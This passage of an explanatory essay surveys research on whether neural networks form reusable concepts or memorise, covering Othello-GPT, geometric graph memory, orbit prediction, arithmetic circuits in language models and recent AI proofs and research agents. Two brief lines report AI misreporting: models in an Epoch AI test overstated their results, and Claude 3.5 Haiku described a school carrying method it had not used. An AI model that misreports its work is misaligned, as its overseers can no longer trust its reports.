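A shortage of room can also prevent a network from learning general patterns. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained networks on a mixture of 32 numerical tasks, some much rarer than others. Each task had several features to learn, and each feature had a value for reducing the overall loss:

value = how often the task occurs × how much the feature matters for that task

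In most of the experiments, a task's second feature mattered a quarter as much as the first, and the third a ninth as much. Suppose one task makes up 10 per cent of the data and another 1 per cent. The third feature of the common task has a value of 10 per cent × 1/9, or about 1.1 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the first feature of the rare task. A network with room for only three features will therefore learn all three from the common task.

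The researchers also withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time. Small networks learned a little about the task each time it appeared, then lost it while training on the common tasks. Larger networks retained more and built on it. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added new tasks to the training data of language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

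Too little capacity can therefore stop a network from memorising individual examples, but it can also make the network discard rare patterns. For unusual subjects, larger models might have more organised concepts than smaller ones, even though they have more capacity to memorise.

### When training covers every question

The experiments on division, grammar and Markov chains all left some cases out of training, so generalising helped on the test. When training covers every case, a network large enough to store them all in a table can do well on the test without generalising.

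In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland trained a minimal transformer on a closed set of 92 sentences, such as "robin can fly". The sentences combine eight living things with four relations, so a table with 32 rows could predict the last word as well as any system. After "robin can", for example, the table would give "fly", "move" and "grow" a probability of one third each.

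The transformer first learned which endings go with each relation, for example that "grow" follows "can" much more often than "sing" does, rather than filling in one row after another. It took account of which living thing the sentence was about only later. Its representations of the eight living things came to reflect how similar those things were in the data. The similarities between these representations had an average correlation of 0.73 with those in ten existing language models.

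The training never required the network to compare one living thing with another. Jones and McClelland link this kind of learning to a mathematical theory in which networks learn the strongest distinctions in their data first. Broad groups such as plants and animals account for more of the variation than the differences between two birds, so networks learn the broad groups first. This is evidence of shared categories, but it doesn't show that the network could use them for another task.

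### Two ways to remember a map

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, provide stronger evidence. They trained networks to memorise graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) with connections (edges) between some of them. One type of graph resembled a railway map on which many separate lines run out from a central station. Given one node, the network had to name a neighbouring one. Training included every edge, and a network could not have guessed a missing edge from the others.

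A network can store such a map in two ways. If Φ(u) is the list of numbers that represents station u, the two ways of scoring station v as its neighbour are

associative memory: score = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

geometric memory: score = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

In associative memory, the lists are arbitrary labels, and the weights W contain a table of which stations are neighbours. In geometric memory, the score is high when the two lists are similar, so the arrangement of the stations stores the map without a separate table.

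Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that their networks developed a geometric memory. The first and last stations on a line had never appeared together in an edge, yet their representations were more similar than those of stations on different lines. The same kind of structure appeared in transformers, simpler networks and Mamba, a different type of language model.

The arrangement also helped with another task, in which the researchers gave a network the last station on a line and asked for the first station after the centre. With associative memory, the network would have to look up as many as ten stations in turn, working back along the line without feedback on the steps in between. But some networks with a geometric memory reached up to 100 per cent accuracy on lines for which they had never practised this task, on maps with as many as 50,000 stations. When the researchers fixed the stations'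 representations so that no useful arrangement could form, the networks failed.

### Explanations that don't work

The arrangement also appeared when the researchers trained networks only on the edges, so practice at finding routes was not needed to create it. After further training on the route task, such a network did well on lines that were not part of that training.

Limited capacity can't explain the geometric arrangement either. When the researchers kept the stations' representations fixed during training, the same small networks could store the map as an associative table. The geometric arrangement also appeared in networks trained without weight decay or dropout.

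The table is easier to learn than the geometric arrangement, so difficulty of learning doesn't explain why networks end up with the geometry. On tiny graphs, with a large enough network, an associative table formed after two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. The networks could already answer every question before they reorganised what they had learned. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider this a minimal example of grokking.

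The last explanation they reject is that the arrangement is a shorter description of the data. For a circular railway with 1,000 stations, a table needs about 10 bits to record which station comes after each one, or about 10,000 bits in total. Giving each station a position on the circle takes about the same. For sparse maps like this one, they calculate that the table is at most twice as large as the geometric memory. In arithmetic, by contrast, a rule can be much shorter than the table of answers.

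### A bias towards large-scale structure

Their own explanation is that training favours the large-scale structure of a graph. Imagine twelve stations arranged like the hours on a clock, each with an edge to the stations on either side. Give station j the number cos(30° × j), which changes gradually around the circle. Adding the numbers of a station's two neighbours gives

cos(30° × (j + 1)) + cos(30° × (j − 1)) = 2 cos 30° × cos(30° × j) ≈ 1.73 × cos(30° × j)

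The pattern stays the same and every number becomes 1.73 times as large. Mathematicians call such a pattern an eigenvector and the factor its eigenvalue. A pattern that changes twice as fast has a factor of 1. Repeating the calculation five times brings in information from stations up to five steps away and multiplies the slow pattern by about 15.6, but leaves the fast one the same size. The slow patterns therefore contain most of the information about how distant stations are related.

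Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a very simple two-layer network that couldn't store an associative table. Training preserved the slow patterns and gradually removed the fast ones, even when the network had far more room than it needed. For a circular graph, the slow patterns place the stations around a circle, with stations 3 and 4 close together and 3 and 9 on opposite sides, although 3 and 9 never appeared together in training.

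This helps to explain where the geometry comes from, but not why a transformer would favour it over the other kind of memory. The simple network could learn only the geometric kind, whereas a transformer can learn either. The researchers leave this question open, but they suspect that transformers use a mixture of the two, because the arrangement in a transformer is similar to the one in the simple network but less tidy.

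Some networks stored the map in a different arrangement, with neighbouring stations far apart and stations two steps away close together. Closeness in the arrangement therefore didn't mean that two stations were close on the railway.

### Organisation without necessity

When training includes every edge, the premises about unstored queries can't explain why a network develops more than a table. But a station's position is still a good candidate for a reusable variable, because the network can use it both to name neighbours and to find a route. Organised concepts might therefore form even when a network doesn't need them.

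So far, this tendency has been seen in artificial tasks. This kind of organisation can also cause mistakes. A network with a geometric memory may treat two things as connected just because they are close together in the arrangement.

The result also doesn't settle what a network would learn from a complete arithmetic table. The experiments on modular division trained networks on 30 to 70 per cent of the table, so every network had unseen divisions left for a test. A more direct experiment would train a large network on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It would then apply Evans's method by teaching the network a new symbol for one of the numbers through a few sums and checking whether it gets other sums with that symbol right.

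## What has been found inside trained models

Researchers looking inside a network need some idea of what to look for, and this is easiest to get when they know exactly what produced its training data. The best-studied case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

### A board that the data never described

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so knowing which squares are occupied isn't enough to work out which moves are legal.

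In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named the square where a player had just put a disc. Nothing in the data indicated that the squares formed a grid, that there were two colours or that discs could change colour. On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

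The network was probably far too small to store the games. It has about 25 million weights, which could hold about 90 million bits at the rate Morris and colleagues measured. If a player typically has eight legal moves, each move takes 3 bits to record and a game of 60 moves takes 180. The 20 million games would then take 3.6 billion bits, 40 times what the network could hold.

Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation. Othello has four possible opening moves, and they removed every game that began with one of them, a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest still predicted legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time. Some test positions could have come up in training through a different order of moves, but the network had never received the lists of moves it was tested on. The success premise therefore holds for this small domain.

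To test whether the network represented the board, the researchers trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the network's internal states. The best probes, which were themselves small neural networks, misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for similar probes on an untrained network. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the internal state, misclassified at least 20 per cent.

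Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why the earlier linear probes had failed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, but the earlier probes had been trained to detect black and white. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's. Converting one description into the other means combining the disc's owner with whose turn it is, in a way that a linear formula can't. Linear probes trained to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99.6 per cent of squares. A probe can therefore fail just because the researchers chose the wrong variable.

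### Changing the board

Both groups also tested whether the network used the information the probes had found. They edited its internal state in the middle of a game, so that the probe's output changed for the disc on one square, and checked whether the network now predicted the legal moves for the altered board. If the altered board allowed nine moves, for example, they counted the illegal moves among the network's top nine predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

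| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's colour by adjusting the state until the probe's report changes | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, producing a board that no legal game could reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Changing a disc's colour by adding a fixed list of numbers to the state | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc by adding a fixed list of numbers to the state | 2.73 | 0.02 |

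The network used its representation of the board to predict moves. The impossible boards are especially good evidence of this, because no training game could have included them. Each square has its own state, and these states combine freely and affect many different moves. This supports grading the representation as reusable variables, although so far only within the task of predicting moves.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board, with very similar features. The board representation found in Othello-GPT is therefore not specific to that model's design.

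### Many local rules

The interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) found evidence that Othello-GPT works out the board position by applying many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. The network can't replay a whole game one move at a time, as a person would, because it has eight layers and a game can have 60 moves.

One of these rules is roughly that if a player has moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. Other parts of the network recognise arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such arrangements, and for about 75 per cent of them the report found a neuron (a small computing unit) that responded almost perfectly to the arrangement or to a group containing it. Switching off one of these neurons in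 the middle layers made the corresponding move slightly less likely and barely affected other moves.

Nanda and colleagues had also found signs of a shortcut. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one that completed its representation of the board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a few simple cues may be enough to identify them. However, editing the board representation still changed the network's predictions in late positions, so the shortcut had not replaced it.

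Many of the local rules in Othello-GPT compute what is on each square, and other parts of the network use the result. The network can therefore have reusable variables even if it calculates them with many separate rules. This weakens the argument people sometimes make that the local rules show Othello-GPT has no model of the game.

Whether Othello-GPT has a general rule for trapping discs is less clear. One reader of the report pointed out that a computer chip adds numbers with many simple local operations, none of which looks like addition. Othello-GPT's rules might together form a single parallel algorithm in the same way, if a short description could generate them all. The report could not rule this out, but considered it more likely that the rules are independent. In that case the network had to learn about trapping discs separately in each part of the board, and it does not qualify as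 a coherent model.

### Predicting orbits without using gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately in the seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

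Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and turned the planets' positions into 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. In new solar systems, the squared error of its predictions was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet would not move.

The researchers then trained the same network a little further on a new task, predicting the force of gravity on each planet. According to Newton,

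F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, the network received the correct forces at 1 per cent of the points on each orbit. Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces separately for each planet, so the network needed only the planet's direction and distance from the sun, which it could work out from the coordinates. Its predictions were still poor. A simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, and copied the forces from the most similar examples, did well.

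In a larger test, software searched for the formula that best described the network's predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same software found Newton's law all five times when applied to the predictions of the method that had the true values.

The strange formulas are probably not laws the network has learned. The software always returns some formula, and if the predictions are poor, it may just be fitting their errors. The larger test also has a problem, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit when the sun is much heavier. In computational mechanics terms, two planets with different masses can belong to the same causal state. Even a perfect predictor of orbits wouldn't need to represent the mass, although calculating the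 force requires it.

To address this, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two correct forces from each test system during the extra training. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do depend on both masses. The formula was still wrong, so the missing masses can't be the whole explanation.

They gave a similar test to three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a list of a planet's positions and the correct forces for ten of them, but wasn't told that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining forces were poor, yet all three can state Newton's law when asked. A model that fails this kind of test may therefore have the relevant knowledge but not have applied it to the new task.

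### The same test on Othello

Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on Othello and then gave them small new tasks. For each task, they randomly labelled every board 0 or 1 and showed the transformer 100 examples. A transformer that extrapolates from the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position.

The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71. The trained transformer scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.84 for the untrained one. It was especially likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that it had learned enough about the board to find the legal moves, and relied on those moves when given a new task.

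Their results were more favourable in another test, which used tasks with meaningful answers, such as determining whether there are more black or white discs on the board.

| New task | Accuracy without Othello training | Accuracy after Othello training |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Whether black has more discs along the edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

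Training on legal moves had evidently given the transformer something it could reuse for a different task, counting discs, although the researchers didn't edit its internal board to check that the new answers depended on it. The tests with random labels suggest that the network doesn't automatically rely on the board when it has only a few examples to learn from. There is evidence that the orbit network learned useful patterns in the data, but not that it learned a coherent model of gravity. Vafa and colleagues tested only its behaviour, so it might contain variables that their tests didn't reveal.

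### How language models add

Ordinary text has no equivalent of the Othello board for researchers to look for. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a different method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network, used it to trace which internal features influenced which others for a given prompt, and then changed those features in the original model to check the result. They reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

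One of the prompts was 36 + 59. The model computed the answer along two paths at once. One estimated the sum, and the other determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The two results together are enough to give the answer, since a sum between 88 and 97 that ends in 5, for example, must be 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

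The path for the last digit uses a small lookup table, much like the one in Levesque's Book B. The feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" was also active in texts that didn't look like sums. One was an academic reference in which the model had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume, which meant adding 36 to a year ending in 9. Changing such features shifted the model's answers in the expected way, which shows that the features help cause those answers. Together, these findings are good evidence that the model has reusable variables.

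A commercial model's training text probably contains nearly every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 many times over, so this case is also close to complete coverage. The model had plenty of room to store the answers, but it still calculated the sum from parts. This doesn't prove that a network would organise a complete table if it had nothing else to learn, because the training text also contained longer sums, dates and prices, for which a general method is useful.

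In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, including Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They found that a small share of the neurons accounted for most of the models' performance on arithmetic. Each of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as a subtraction whose answer was between 150 and 180.

Such rules can produce an exact answer when enough of them apply. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180 and another favours answers ending in 8. Together they leave 158, 168 and 178. A third rule, which favours numbers with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, leaves only 158, the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons whose rules matched a given problem, and accuracy fell much more than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons. The model was therefore using the rules, but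 each rule alone supports only the grade of shared categories, because it treats a group of problems alike.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found more order in the same kind of model in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). The three models they studied represent a whole number partly by its position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, each step is 36 degrees. The number 36 is therefore at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. Adding the angles gives

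216° + 324° = 540° = 360° + 180°

which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of numbers ending in 5. When the researchers replaced the models' internal states with ones calculated from these circles, the replacements had much of the same effect on the answers. The models therefore have a representation of numbers that many of the partial rules could share.

These accounts are compatible. A neuron that responds to every tenth number may be detecting a position on a circle that represents all numbers, even if it looks like an isolated rule when studied alone. The evidence favours reusable variables for numbers. It is weaker for a coherent model of arithmetic, since systems that combine rough rules sometimes make mistakes that the school method would avoid.

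### Facts, line lengths and calendars

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence that ended "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", and when they used features for the Byzantine Empire instead, it answered "Constantinople".

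The model was therefore using its representation of Texas as a variable that could hold quite different places. This is the kind of recombination Evans required, and the representation clearly had a causal role in the answer. The researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so recall and combination both contributed to the same answer.

Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so the example is less informative about new combinations. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans used invented facts instead. They trained models on pairs of facts in separate documents, for example that one invented person is married to a second and that the second was born in a certain city. When asked where the first person's spouse was born, the models did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately, but much better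 if they could write down the intermediate step. Models therefore cannot always combine facts they have learned separately, although writing can partly make up for this.

Another Anthropic study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a roughly fixed width. The model has to keep track of how many characters it has read on the current line, although it receives tokens rather than characters. If lines are 40 characters wide and the current one has 35, a nine-letter word won't fit, so a line break should come first.

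The model represents the number of characters in the line as a position along a curve in its internal state, and represents the line's width in a similar way. Part of the network rotates one curve against the other, which makes it easy to detect that the end of the line is near. Another part compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Replacing the state for one count with the state for another changed where the model predicted the line break. Inserting "@@", which has a special role in records of code changes, disrupted the count, producing something like an optical illusion. The separate states for count, width and word length could become reusable variables, but the study followed them through only one task.

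Models also arrange some ordinary concepts in circles and curves. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent days of the week and months of the year as circles. The models used these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and moving a day's representation around the circle changed the answer accordingly.

Dhruva Karkada and colleagues offered an explanation in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so March appears near May about as often as August appears near October. They proved that this regularity leads simple models of word statistics to arrange the months in a circle. The circle remained when they removed every sentence that named two months, because other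 words, such as those for weather and holidays, also vary with the season.

This resembles the geometric memory that formed in networks trained on railway maps. Word counts are enough to produce such a circle, so it requires no understanding of the calendar. By itself, the circle shows only that related things have related representations, which is compatible with shared categories. The experiments by Engels and colleagues support a higher grade for days and months because they show that models use the circles to calculate.

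### Questions nobody had answered

An ordinary test of the success premise can be spoiled if its questions leak into the training text, but the training text can't contain the solution to an unsolved problem.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Leslie Valiant had formulated the problem in 1979. It concerns two quantities that can be calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

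determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, the determinant and the permanent are each a combination of about 2.4 × 10^18 products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs only a few thousand operations. The proofs established that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson had singled out an earlier AI result, which showed that the permanent of a table with n rows requires at least on the order of n² log log n operations. That is only slightly more than n², so it was still very far from VP ≠ VNP.

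According to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, an internal research version of Claude produced Anthropic's proof, wrote the accompanying paper and translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's proof followed about six hours later and used a partly different approach. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written programs checked Anthropic's version. The next day, OpenAI released nine more papers, one of which proved that the best possible exponent for multiplying square matrices is exactly 2.25.

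These results show that AI systems can do more than return answers people have already written down. Search alone doesn't explain the results. A system that tries enough steps and has a reliable checker will eventually find a proof if one exists, but a 1,000-step proof with only ten options for each step has 10^1,000 possible sequences, far too many to try. Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether it leads anywhere useful, so whatever proposed the steps must have been extremely selective. Finding out how it represented the problem would require looking inside it.

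Epoch AI, a research group, tested a different kind of discovery in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and measured how much of the human method's improvement they achieved:

score = improvement from the model's method / improvement from the human method

With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15 per cent and Claude Fable 5 scored 2 per cent. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. Because the newer models already knew of the human method, only the two older ones provide a clean test of the success premise.

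Another study gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the answers were neither in their training data nor online. The agents had six days and $3,000 for running the models, plus computing time. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the original authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, written by the researchers who ran the study, says that the agents had impressive ideas but dropped them too soon because of poor data, and rarely changed course afterwards. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample.

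Results on routine research are less extreme. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of internal tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code to run finished models. The success premise is evidently true for a wide range of new problems, but success depends heavily on the kind of problem, and a model that can complete a hard proof can still fail at a modest research project.

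### How much comes from prediction

All of these systems were trained with reinforcement learning as well as next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning can reward methods that appear in no text. The systems can also write long chains of reasoning, run programs and make many attempts. The proof of VP ≠ VNP shows what this combination can do, but it doesn't show that pretraining alone would have been enough.

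The failures are also hard to interpret. If a system still can't invent the method after both pretraining and later training, there is some reason to doubt that pretraining alone would succeed. But the agents may have had the concepts they needed and failed because they chose their experiments badly or gave up too early. In that case, the limit might be in the later training or the software around the model.

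One way to separate the contributions is to give a base model many attempts at each problem. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt, while a model trained with reinforcement learning always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. The base model solves about two problems with one attempt at each, and about 99 with 256 attempts at each.

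In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts. This suggests that the later training had mainly made existing abilities more reliable. In the same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with reinforcement learning for much longer, and it solved some kinds of problem that its base model never solved in any number of attempts they tested. Later training can therefore make existing abilities more reliable and add new ones, and the balance probably depends on the amount of training.

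Othello-GPT was trained only on prediction, as were the base models in which Nikankin and colleagues found partial rules and Kantamneni and Tegmark found circles. Claude 3.5 Haiku had later training, which could in principle have produced its features for Texas or for the length of a line, but pretraining is the more likely source because such facts and formats are common in ordinary text. For VP ≠ VNP, one could test whether later training mattered by giving the system's base model the same checker and amount of computation.
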